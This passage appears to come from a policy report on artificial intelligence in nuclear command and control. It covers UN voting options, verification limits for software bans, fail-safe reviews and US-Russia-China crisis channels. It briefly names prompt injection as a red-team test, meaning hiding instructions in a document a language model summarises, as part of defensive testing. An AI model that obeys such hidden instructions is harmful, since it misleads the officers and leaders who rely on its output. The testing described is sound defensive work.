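Abstaining would be easier to arrange with those allies. It would signal to other governments that Washington accepted the principle but not the whole text, which is close to the position in the joint explanation. It would also spare the United States the awkwardness of voting with Russia and North Korea against human control. But an abstention would give the resolution no support, and other governments might still ask why Washington could not vote for a rule it says it follows.

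The third choice is for the United States to introduce its own resolution. Its 2022 resolution against destructive anti-satellite missile tests passed easily. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which dealt only with non-military uses and passed without a vote. Many of the 44 countries that abstained in 2025 might support an American resolution on NC3, especially if Britain and France co-sponsored it.

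A rival text could divide support and duplicate work. In 2018 the Assembly adopted competing American and Russian resolutions on cyber security, and two groups then discussed much the same subject. Mexico's supporters could also propose amendments to an American draft, and Washington could not stop a majority from adopting them.

The current administration has promised to reject UN control over AI, so it would find it difficult to sponsor any UN text. However, a resolution restating a national promise would give the UN no control over American software. Refusing to take part also does not keep AI off the UN agenda. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 another Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, despite objections from the United States and the European Union. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда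 при ООН* (2026) identifies it as a Russian draft that excluded military uses.

On the nuclear question, Washington should offer Mexico the amendments and vote yes if Mexico accepts the important ones, which concern the scope of paragraph 1 and the benefits of AI. If Mexico refuses, Washington should abstain, preferably with Britain and France, and explain which wording it could support. A separate American resolution is worth pursuing only if negotiations with Mexico fail and several countries without nuclear weapons are willing to sponsor it. A no vote would make sense against a text that banned useful warning software or created an intrusive inspection body, but resolution 80/23 did neither.

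### All states or only those with nuclear weapons

Paragraph 4 gave governments an opportunity to propose a new text at the 2026 session. Russia's argument about the forum applies to any such text. Talks limited to nuclear-armed states could cover details that no government would reveal to the whole Assembly, such as how warning officers check a model's output. Those states would also have to carry out whatever they agreed. But other countries could suffer from a mistaken launch even if no missile was aimed at them, so they have a legitimate interest in the rule.

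The Assembly also includes all nine nuclear-armed states, whereas a P5 statement would leave out four of them. The Assembly can state the principle for everyone while smaller groups work out the procedures. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is not a good reason to oppose the principle, particularly when the dialogue promised at Shenzhen has no date.

A meeting can do less when the nuclear-armed states do not attend. In December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the UN by calling for human control of nuclear weapons because of the risks from AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers stayed away. The appeal adds to the political pressure on them, but the states that attended could not change any nuclear command system.

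All the P5 attend the NPT review conferences, and because the parties decide by consensus, none of them has to fear losing a vote. An agreed sentence on AI would carry more weight with the P5 than one they had voted against in the General Assembly. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A single party can also block the entire final document over an unrelated dispute. The 2026 conference ended without consensus, as did those of 2015 and 2022, so no draft language on AI became an agreed commitment.

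The national reports submitted for the 2026 conference did not depend on consensus, so the Russian and American promises in them still stand. Those promises are the kind of published policy that paragraph 2 urges. Washington could support a UN request for such reports from all nine nuclear-armed states without waiting for a future NPT conference to reach consensus.

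## Negotiated limits and whether they could be verified

National reports let each government choose how to describe its own conduct. A negotiated limit would set specific obligations for each side, giving Washington grounds to complain when another state broke one. The main difficulty is verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, because most of these limits would apply to software inside a nuclear-armed state's most secret system.

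### Four possible limits

The narrowest limit would forbid launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. It would outlaw automated retaliation but leave warning and planning software alone. The United States would give up nothing it has said it wants, while Russia would lose Perimeter's automatic mode, if that exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. The word "currently" suggests he did not want to rule it out for good.

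Su and colleagues suggest a somewhat wider ban, on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They would consider extending it to every vehicle that can carry a nuclear or a conventional weapon, so that states could not evade it by calling their systems conventional. They think nobody operates an autonomous nuclear weapon yet, which makes this a good time to ban them. But the drafters would have to define "autonomous", since every ballistic missile steers itself after launch. If the word referred only to the launch decision, Russia could keep its Poseidon torpedo by having an officer order each voyage. If it also covered what the weapon does after launch, Russia might have to give up Poseidon, and the United States might have to restrict conventional drones large enough to carry a nuclear bomb.

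A ban on AI in named functions would reach further into NC3. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to decision-making and "force direction", which includes launch. An agreement could forbid AI from declaring an attack, releasing launch authority or choosing a nuclear target by itself, and allow the other uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes much further, supporting a binding ban on AI in nuclear "deployment pipelines" and either a ban or tight limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. On public evidence, the United States would give up the most under that version, because its commanders have openly said they want AI to support decisions. Nobody outside China and Russia knows what those countries would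 give up.

A third possibility is for other countries to adopt the same confirmation rule that the United States could adopt for itself. No state could launch on warning unless a source that did not use AI also showed an attack. The 1979 training tape incident shows why the second source would need its own data as well as its own software, since a conventional program fed from the same computer would have repeated the error. A country that intends to ride out an attack would lose nothing under the rule. The burden would be greatest for a government that wants to launch on warning but has few sensors. Russia has many warning radars but few warning satellites, while China is still building its system and would have to pay for two ways of processing the data from the start.

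The broadest limit would ban cyber or AI-enabled attacks on another state's NC3. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) describes an early proposal by Scott Malcomson of the think tank New America that the United States, Russia and China promise not to disable each other's nuclear systems digitally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposes that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with nuclear command and warning systems.

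This limit would restrict conventional war plans. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) explains that states increasingly rely on the same command and intelligence systems for nuclear and non-nuclear missions. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders might want to disable a network that directs China's conventional missiles, but the ban would protect that network if it also carried nuclear orders. China and Russia would have to leave American missile-warning satellites alone, even though these also help defend American forces against conventional missiles. The United States could keep its options against North Korea by making the agreement only with Moscow and Beijing.

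### Why software is hard to inspect

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. The count was useful because missiles are large, their bases are known, and a state needs time to add many warheads.

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to let AI declare an attack by itself, and American inspectors went to a Chinese command centre to check. They would first have to find the right computer. Satellites can show a country building a silo or a submarine, but Lin notes that they cannot show AI work done indoors. The banned program could run on an ordinary server in another building or city.

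If the inspectors found the computer, they would need to see the code running on it, not a copy prepared for their visit. They could later use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file, to confirm that the file had not changed, but it would give them no information about files they had never seen.

Inspectors would then have to work out what the program did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear arms control, where experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, with the immature methods for explaining what goes on inside a neural network. The same model could be used as an adviser or as the authority that declares an attack, depending on where its output goes, and an engineer could change that destination by editing one line in a settings file.

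Operators could install a different version of the software as soon as the inspectors left. Only continuous monitoring would prevent this, and no government is likely to let a rival connect a monitoring device to its nuclear command system.

Finally, the inspection would itself create a danger. An attacker can use a model's parameters to calculate inputs that will fool it, the alarm threshold to plan an attack that stays below it, and a diagram of the network to choose which links to cut. American inspectors confirming that China was keeping its promise could therefore also learn how to defeat its warning system.

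Counting computer chips would not solve the verification problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale AI, where inspectors can measure computing power. A program that classifies missile tracks may need far less of it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, adds that nuclear inspectors can define in advance how much uranium or plutonium matters. Nobody can define a dangerous amount of computing power in the same way, because data, training methods and design matter too.

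Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find a similar pattern across 24 military technologies. Arms control does worst when outsiders cannot tell military from civilian uses and the technology is so widespread that inspecting it would expose many other secrets. This "dead zone" includes drones and cyber weapons, and almost no technology in it has come under an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into it, and the steps of an NC3 inspection give good reason to believe their forecast.

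### How much openness a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this difficulty into a condition. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but openness also helps the other side in a war or an arms race. Let *t* be the chance that a violation comes to light, which rises as a state opens itself to monitoring. If *t*<sub>needed</sub> is the lowest value that deters cheating and *t*<sub>safe</sub> is the highest that the state can bear, a deal is possible only if

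*t*<sub>needed</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>safe</sub>

In a simplified calculation, suppose a state gains *G* by cheating unnoticed and loses *L* if caught. It has no incentive to cheat if the chance of exposure, *t*, is at least *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, that chance must be at least 20%. With a gain of 16 and the same loss, it must be at least 80%.

The right-hand side depends on what else the inspectors learn. In the model, an inspecting state that learns enough may prefer to attack or build up its forces rather than keep the agreement, and the other state refuses inspections because it expects this. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. A deal also needs no inspections if each side's own intelligence already reveals enough about the other.

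They find this pattern in several negotiations. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal how weak its defences were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles solved part of the problem with a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

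China or Russia might refuse to show inspectors NC3 software even if it broke no rule. Iraq obstructed inspections after 1991, even once it had stopped its weapons programmes. Inspectors needed access to the security office that had hidden the programmes, but the same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Washington took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt.

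Inspections of NC3 code almost certainly couldn't be thorough enough to deter violations without revealing more than a government could safely share. A government that launches on warning might gain a lot from faster AI, so only a high chance of being caught would deter it from cheating. But it could safely reveal very little, because an enemy planning a first strike would value information about its command system above almost anything else. If deterring a violation took a 60% chance of detection, and each side could safely accept only inspections that gave a 5% chance, a compromise at 30% would be too weak to deter cheating and would still reveal too much.

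The model's assumptions may even be too optimistic for software. One is that monitoring never makes an innocent state look guilty, but a routine security update could look like a violation. Another is that successful cheating becomes known at once, but a banned program could run in a warning centre for decades without anyone abroad finding out.

### What inspectors could see

Some of what surrounds the software is easier to observe.

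| Feature | What it could show | How a state could cheat | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Which steps need a person | Keep a different set for wartime | Whom an enemy should attack first |
| Staffing | Whether crews are on duty | Keep crews who have nothing to decide | Where the posts are and when shifts change |
| Exercises | Whether orders wait minutes for people or pass in seconds | Turn off the automatic mode for the exercise | How fast the state can respond |
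| Physical switches | Whether a signal can pass before someone closes a circuit | Run another line around the switch | The layout of the command post |

The physical switch is the most useful because an inspector can test it without reading any code. If the only line from the computer to the transmitter passes through a switch that two people must hold closed, the computer cannot send a launch order by itself, whatever program it runs. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the test lets inspectors check one fact while revealing little else.

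But a state could hide another line, and one altered command post might be enough to launch. Suppose one of a country's 20 command posts has a bypass, and inspectors visit three posts at random each year. If they always recognise a bypass, they have a 15% chance of finding it in the first year and about a 56% chance over five years. By the simplified calculation, a 15% chance deters cheating only if the gain is less than about 18% of the loss. The gain may be that small for a state whose submarines already guarantee retaliation, but this is less likely for a state that expects an attack on its leaders.

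No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival into three wartime command posts a year. Governments could instead demonstrate the switch at a training site. The method is familiar from New START, under which each side exhibited new types of missile to the other. But those exhibitions helped inspectors recognise weapons they would later see at real bases. A demonstration without later inspections would show only that the state knew how to build a human step into its system. It would still give engineers from both countries a reason to discuss what such a step requires.

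The switch also covers only the launch. An officer could hold it closed because of a model's false warning of an attack, so the switch would not help verify limits on AI in warning or advice.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A country's own cleared experts could audit the code without exposing it to other countries, and they might find faults. But their audit would reassure a foreign government only if that government trusted them, and a Chinese or Russian auditor who reported a violation could expect to be punished at home.

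### Limits on conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should limit use rather than possession. The ban on attacking NC3 is such a limit. The victim would see the effects of an attack on its own systems, so nobody would need to inspect the attacker's software. They acknowledge the drawback that a state can respond only after the damage is done. Here, the damage could include a nuclear war that started because a government lost its warning satellites and assumed a nuclear attack was coming.

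Such rules have precedents. Su and colleagues propose learning from two agreements between Washington and Moscow, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement covered peacetime interference with command and control networks when it could injure people or damage equipment. The arms control treaties of 1972 forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used for verification, as did New START until it expired. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Their agreement covers reactors and fuel plants but not command centres.

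Cyber operations fit these models poorly. A program an intruder places in a network to spy may also be able to disable the network, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder intends. An attack may pass through computers in a third country, so the victim may accuse the wrong government. A ban on disruption that still allowed spying would be easier to accept, since no major power will give up spying. But it would leave the intruder inside the network when a crisis began.

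A better rule would forbid all intrusion into a short list of systems that serve only nuclear forces, and forbid disrupting systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The list would show an enemy which links matter most, and it might imply that everything else was a legitimate target. The parties could describe types of system, such as early-warning satellites and links that carry launch orders, without naming particular ones.

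American and Chinese experts have at least shown that they can discuss this without exchanging secrets. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) assembled unclassified material for that purpose. The governments have not turned this work into a rule, and the United States would have to decide whether protecting its own warning system was worth leaving some Chinese and Russian networks alone in a conventional war. That trade is probably worthwhile for early-warning satellites, because a President who has lost them has less reason to wait. Its value is less clear for a network that mainly directs conventional missiles.

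### Bans that nobody can check

An unverified ban can hold if nobody gains much by breaking it. In the simplified calculation, the chance of exposure needed to deter cheating falls toward zero as the gain from cheating does. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never let AI make the most important decision of their lives, and that this is why Biden and Xi could so easily promise to keep it under human control. If that is right, a ban on launch without a human decision needs hardly any verification.

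The usual counter-example is the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have notoriously violated it. Secret automation offers less than Soviet leaders thought secret biological weapons did, but it could still reassure a leader who feared a decapitation strike. The argument in AI Frontiers is also about leaders who trust their own judgement while they are alive, whereas automated retaliation is meant for use after they are dead. The unverified ban is therefore fairly safe with a state whose forces and command system would survive an attack, but it would be a poor basis for trusting North Korea.

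The incentive to comply is weaker still for limits on AI in warning and advice, where a secret violation might save minutes in every crisis. The confirmation rule falls in between. A government that breaks it gains some speed but raises its risk of launching on a false alarm, so its generals have a reason to follow the rule.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to arms control more generally, arguing that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and avoids confronting them to protect the process. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives this some support. How much this matters depends on what the United States would lose by being the only party to comply. It would lose almost nothing under the launch ban, which it would want to observe anyway. A ban on AI in warning might leave it with slower or less accurate software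 than its rivals. If it alone refrained from attacking NC3, it could lose important options in a conventional war. An agreement not to attack NC3 should therefore let each party suspend its obligations in response to a serious violation.

### What China and Russia want

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The pandemic halted its inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Vladimir Putin later offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned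 this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. By December no negotiations had begun with either country.

Any agreement on AI would thus start without working inspections or a forum for settling complaints. But limits on AI do not have to wait for limits on warheads. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, but thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear questions. It also argues that AI does not change too fast for diplomacy, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement would deal with capabilities that take years to settle. That argument is persuasive for launch systems, which last for decades, but less so for a language model that a staff officer can start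 using tomorrow.

China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. When New START expired, its foreign ministry said that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", the Oman Observer reported. That objection would not apply to a rule on AI itself, because the rule would not count warheads. But China would still have a reason to resist inspection, because a state with fewer weapons depends more on hiding them. The United States would therefore do better to offer China a ban without inspections, or a ban on conduct, than to begin with verification.

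Trump's approach has been broader. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump presented Xi with a "denuclearization" proposal in May and said he had received "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. An American official said in April that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats told Davenport they could not confirm that a written proposal existed. China can more easily ignore a vague proposal on all nuclear weapons than a one-page text on launch decisions.

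China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it called on the other P5 states to negotiate a treaty in which all five would make each other the same promise. American governments have refused, both because allies in Europe and Asia rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack and because Washington doubts promises that nobody can verify. China could reasonably reply that the United States is asking it to accept an unverifiable promise on AI.

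A no-first-use treaty would change American commitments to allies, while a ban on launch without a human decision would change nothing that Washington is known to be doing. If China insists on linking the two proposals, the United States should offer to discuss no first use in the same talks without making agreement on it a condition. American negotiators could use China's own no-first-use policy to argue for the AI limits, because a country that intends never to strike first, and keeps enough forces to retaliate later, has little need for a machine that launches quickly.

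In UN debates on autonomous weapons, Russia has maintained that existing international law is sufficient and that states should choose their own methods of control. Su and colleagues report that Russia considers even a discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate. This makes a ban on AI in named functions unlikely, because it would have to define those forms and degrees. A ban on launch without a human decision would fit Russia's position better, because it would let Moscow choose who makes the decision, whether an officer in a bunker or a minister in a command aircraft. Moscow has also accepted rules on conduct before, in the agreements of 1972 and 1989.

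The three governments last addressed nuclear weapons together in the Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026. In the text published by Xinhua, the leaders promise the undated dialogue on nuclear risks and commit to "maintaining strategic stability", but do not mention limits or reductions. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters, though China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised further coordination at working level.

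The Arms Control Association considers the declaration weaker than the P5 statement of 2022, which also mentioned progress toward a world without nuclear weapons. It adds that the P5 have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. But the Shenzhen text makes it harder for China to refuse any discussion of nuclear risk with the United States and Russia. Because the text covers risks and not reductions, China can take part in talks without abandoning its position on warheads. The United States could propose a date for talks and put the launch ban on the first agenda.

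### A treaty or a political accord

If the parties agreed on a limit, they would have to choose its legal form. For the United States to ratify a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but a treaty banning nuclear tests received only 48 votes in 1999. Although the Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, a treaty would still need many Republican votes, and Democrats may not want to help Trump. Their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a betrayal of the United States".

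Senators would also ask how the United States could verify the treaty. It could not verify a ban on AI in warning systems. A treaty on launch decisions would be easier to defend because the United States would lose little if another party cheated, but some senators would then ask why the commitment needed to be a treaty.

A treaty legally binds later governments and shows other countries that both parties in Washington support it, but it is not permanent. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the 1972 treaty on missile defences and Trump did in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

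A politically binding accord needs no ratification, and the parties can revise its definitions as the technology changes. But the next President can abandon it without breaking the law, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Congress could limit this weakness by enacting the launch ban in the Senate's draft defence bill, which would put the American commitment into law.

The United States could also use an executive agreement, which binds a country in international law without a Senate vote. It used this form for the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, so the form would suit a ban on interfering with NC3 in peacetime. An executive agreement would suit limits on weapons less well, because American law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit US armaments in a militarily significant way.

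A political accord is a better way to start the launch ban than a treaty. The United States would give up little if the accord collapsed, while a failed Senate vote on a treaty could make the American promise look weaker than it does now. If Washington and Moscow ever negotiate a successor to New START, they could add the ban as one article. Senators would then be voting mainly on limits on weapons that inspectors can count.

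## Information exchange, fail-safe reviews and crisis channels

Risk-reduction measures such as hotlines, notifications and safety reviews avoid much of the difficulty of negotiating limits on software. Each side wants to inspect the other's compliance with a limit because secretly breaking it may bring an advantage. A state that promises a safety review and then skips it saves only time and money. The other state loses nothing and still has the results of its own review.

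Notifications require a little more trust, but the sender usually has a motive to be honest. A government that announces a missile test wants other governments to believe the announcement, because they might otherwise mistake the test for an attack. Those governments can also track the missile on their own radar.

### Reviews that each state runs for itself

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held a fail-safe review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. By most accounts,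 it led the Navy to change its missile submarines so that a crew could not launch without a code from outside. Congress ordered another review in the fiscal 2022 defence act.

Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test it adequately, and that human judgment was central to every decision. NTI thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. It also sees a shortage of people who could conduct a review, because developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review panel would need both kinds of expert, as well as access to intelligence and cyber units outside NC3, where AI may already influence what leaders believe about a threat.

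Just before the Shenzhen summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) urged the three leaders to commit to such reviews. Each country would conduct its own and would not have to show the others anything. A government could announce that it had completed a review or publish a short summary without secrets. The declaration the leaders issued does not mention AI.

A fail-safe review could easily achieve little. The armed forces might keep the panel away from the most sensitive software, or file its findings and change nothing. Chinese or Russian reviewers would answer to the leaders whose system they were judging, though those leaders also fear an unauthorised launch, which gives them some reason to want honest findings. A panel that reports every five years also cannot keep up with software that engineers update every few months, so some changes, such as giving a model a new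 data source, should trigger a new review.

In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends assessing each proposed use of AI separately, under a common framework written by the Pentagon's nuclear policy offices, STRATCOM, DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Testers would measure how often a model confidently makes things up. Public tests for this exist, but FAS wants testers to use the kind of data the model would handle in service, which may be highly secret. Testers would also check whether operators who are supposed to make the decisions end up just watching the machine make them. They would simulate attacks too, which could include hiding instructions in a document that a language model is about to summarise.

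A use-by-use assessment can miss faults that arise only when tools are used together. A warning tool and a planning tool might each pass, yet fail together because both rely on the same model. STRATCOM would also have a conflict of interest, since it would help run the assessments and would want many of the tools for itself. An independent fail-safe review could address both problems, so the two proposals work better together. The framework is American, but its questions are not secret, and Washington could publish them for other governments to use.

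### A ceiling on accidental launch

Reviews and assessments find faults, but they do not define an acceptable level of risk. The ceiling proposed by Saltini and Pan would define it as an annual chance of accidental launch below one in ten million.

To estimate the risk, analysts would list the events that could start an accident and work out how likely every safeguard is to fail after each one. For a false alert produced by AI, the calculation might be:

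annual chance of launch = false alerts per year × share that backup systems miss × share that officers pass on × share on which leaders launch

This example uses invented figures. It assumes that one false alert occurs every ten years, backups miss one in 100 false alerts, one in 100 of those missed is passed on, and one in 1,000 of the false warnings passed on leads to a launch. The chance of a launch is then one in 100 million per year, well below the ceiling. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

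| Assumption | Chance of accidental launch per year |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 in 100 million |
| Officers trust the machine and pass on one false alert in five | 1 in 5 million |
| Backup systems share the fault and miss half of the false alerts | 1 in 2 million |
| Leaders in a crisis launch on one false warning in ten | 1 in 1 million |

Each change is plausible and would alone push the estimate above the ceiling. All three together raise it to one in 1,000. Analysts would then have to add the risk from every other starting event, including those nobody has anticipated, just as nobody seems to have anticipated the 1979 training tape. Experience cannot correct the estimate either, because confirming the ceiling with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

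A ceiling on the *added* risk would be easier to apply. Saltini and Pan start from the goal that AI should not make nuclear use more likely, and testing for that only requires comparing the new system with the one it replaces. If the new system lets twice as many false warnings reach the leadership, it roughly doubles the risk, whether leaders would launch on one false warning in ten or one in 10,000. The comparison fails if leaders find the new system's warnings more convincing, but it avoids the hardest estimate, which is how likely leaders are to launch on a false warning.

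Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree on safety objectives and lead research on the methods before bringing in other countries. The two governments would not have to exchange their results, so the ceiling would be more useful to engineers comparing designs than to diplomats comparing countries.

### Firebreaks, shared tests and more time

Kimball leaves the design of his automated firebreaks to the technical talks he proposes. The participants might address the danger of two countries' software reacting to each other. For example, a Russian program could detect unusual American activity and recommend a higher alert. An American program could then detect the Russian alert and recommend the same, and after a few rounds both forces would be ready to launch although neither government intended it. A firebreak could prevent the software from raising nuclear readiness by itself,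 or from recommending a higher alert solely because the other side had raised its own.

Kimball also worries about AI-planned attacks on nuclear infrastructure, so another firebreak could go into conventional targeting software. The software could block known nuclear command posts and warning radars from target lists unless a senior commander approved their inclusion. This would prevent a commander from ordering a strike on such a site unknowingly, while still allowing deliberate strikes. The United States could install this safeguard without other countries' agreement, using its own intelligence about where the sites are.

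The two sides would need to exchange only a general description of what their software cannot do. One weakness is that engineers who can install a block can also remove it, and commanders are most likely to want it removed during a war. An enemy who knew about the targeting block might also put a conventional headquarters beside a nuclear command post. Because the block only sends the decision to a commander, this would delay an attack on the headquarters but not prevent it.

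Shared testing standards would be a less ambitious step. Su and colleagues argue that principles such as accountability and reliability testing need technical safety standards behind them, and that small, easily achievable goals would have an immediate effect. For example, experts from several countries could write tests for any system that interprets warning data. The tests could include feeding the system an exercise recording, cutting off one sensor, or asking a language model the same question in different words. Each government would run the tests at home and keep the scores secret. Su and colleagues suggest holding such exchanges at the REAIM summits and in the working groups of an American-led initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. Developers may tune a system to pass a standard set of tests, but the tests would still be an improvement for a state that otherwise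 would not have checked for those faults.

Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, so that officers would have hours to find a mistake. A US president can order this change without a treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to make its plans depend less on launching before enemy warheads landed, though he kept the option. Other governments could not see the change and might not believe it, but it would still make the United States safer from its own false alarms.

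An American change would put silo-based missiles at risk and would not directly slow launch decisions in other countries. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward launch on warning. Kimball pairs the idea with an agreement that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Allies would raise the same objections to that agreement as to a no-first-use treaty, so Washington would do better to pursue the extra decision time separately.

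### Three agreements with Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several risk-reduction measures while each was preparing to destroy the other.

| Agreement | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | A direct link between the two governments for use in emergencies | The link still exists, and the two sides have modernised it several times |
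| Accident measures agreement, 1971 | Safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and immediate notice of certain nuclear incidents and warning-system problems | No expiry date, and neither side has announced a withdrawal |
| Launch-notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of each long-range ballistic missile launch, with the planned date, launch area and impact area | In operation |

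Washington and Moscow set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the leaders took half a day to get through. It carried text rather than speech, which gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, rather than joining the fighting. Having a hotline does not ensure that leaders will talk, however. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the presidents' secure line was not in use.

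The 1971 agreement is the closest precedent for AI. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Tampering with a model that interprets radar data would presumably count as interference, but an internal error might not. The 1979 training tape incident involved no real object and no tampering, so the agreement did not clearly require Washington to notify Moscow. The two governments could close this gap by agreeing to report any false alert, whatever its cause, that leads either of them to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces.

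The 1988 launch notification agreement has survived the worst US-Russian relations in decades. After suspending its part in New START in 2023, Russia said it would keep sending launch notices. In November 2024 it gave the United States brief warning before firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow exchange such messages through permanent risk reduction centres, without having to arrange a meeting first.

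None of these agreements includes China. NTI wants Washington and Beijing to start talks on advance notice of ballistic missile tests, which would complement the existing American-Russian and Russian-Chinese agreements. If such notices went directly to the warning centre, software could compare each new launch with them, and a notice would be less likely to get lost, as Norway's did in 1995. But an attacker could also announce a test to disguise a strike, so a matching notice should reduce officers' concern but not cancel the warning.

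### The dialogue with China

The United States and China announced a new AI dialogue in September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is scheduled "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The governments also promise "a bilateral communication channel" for what the White House calls "SI incidents" and China calls "AI incidents".

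Economic officials did the preparatory work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the summit and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's commerce ministry then said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

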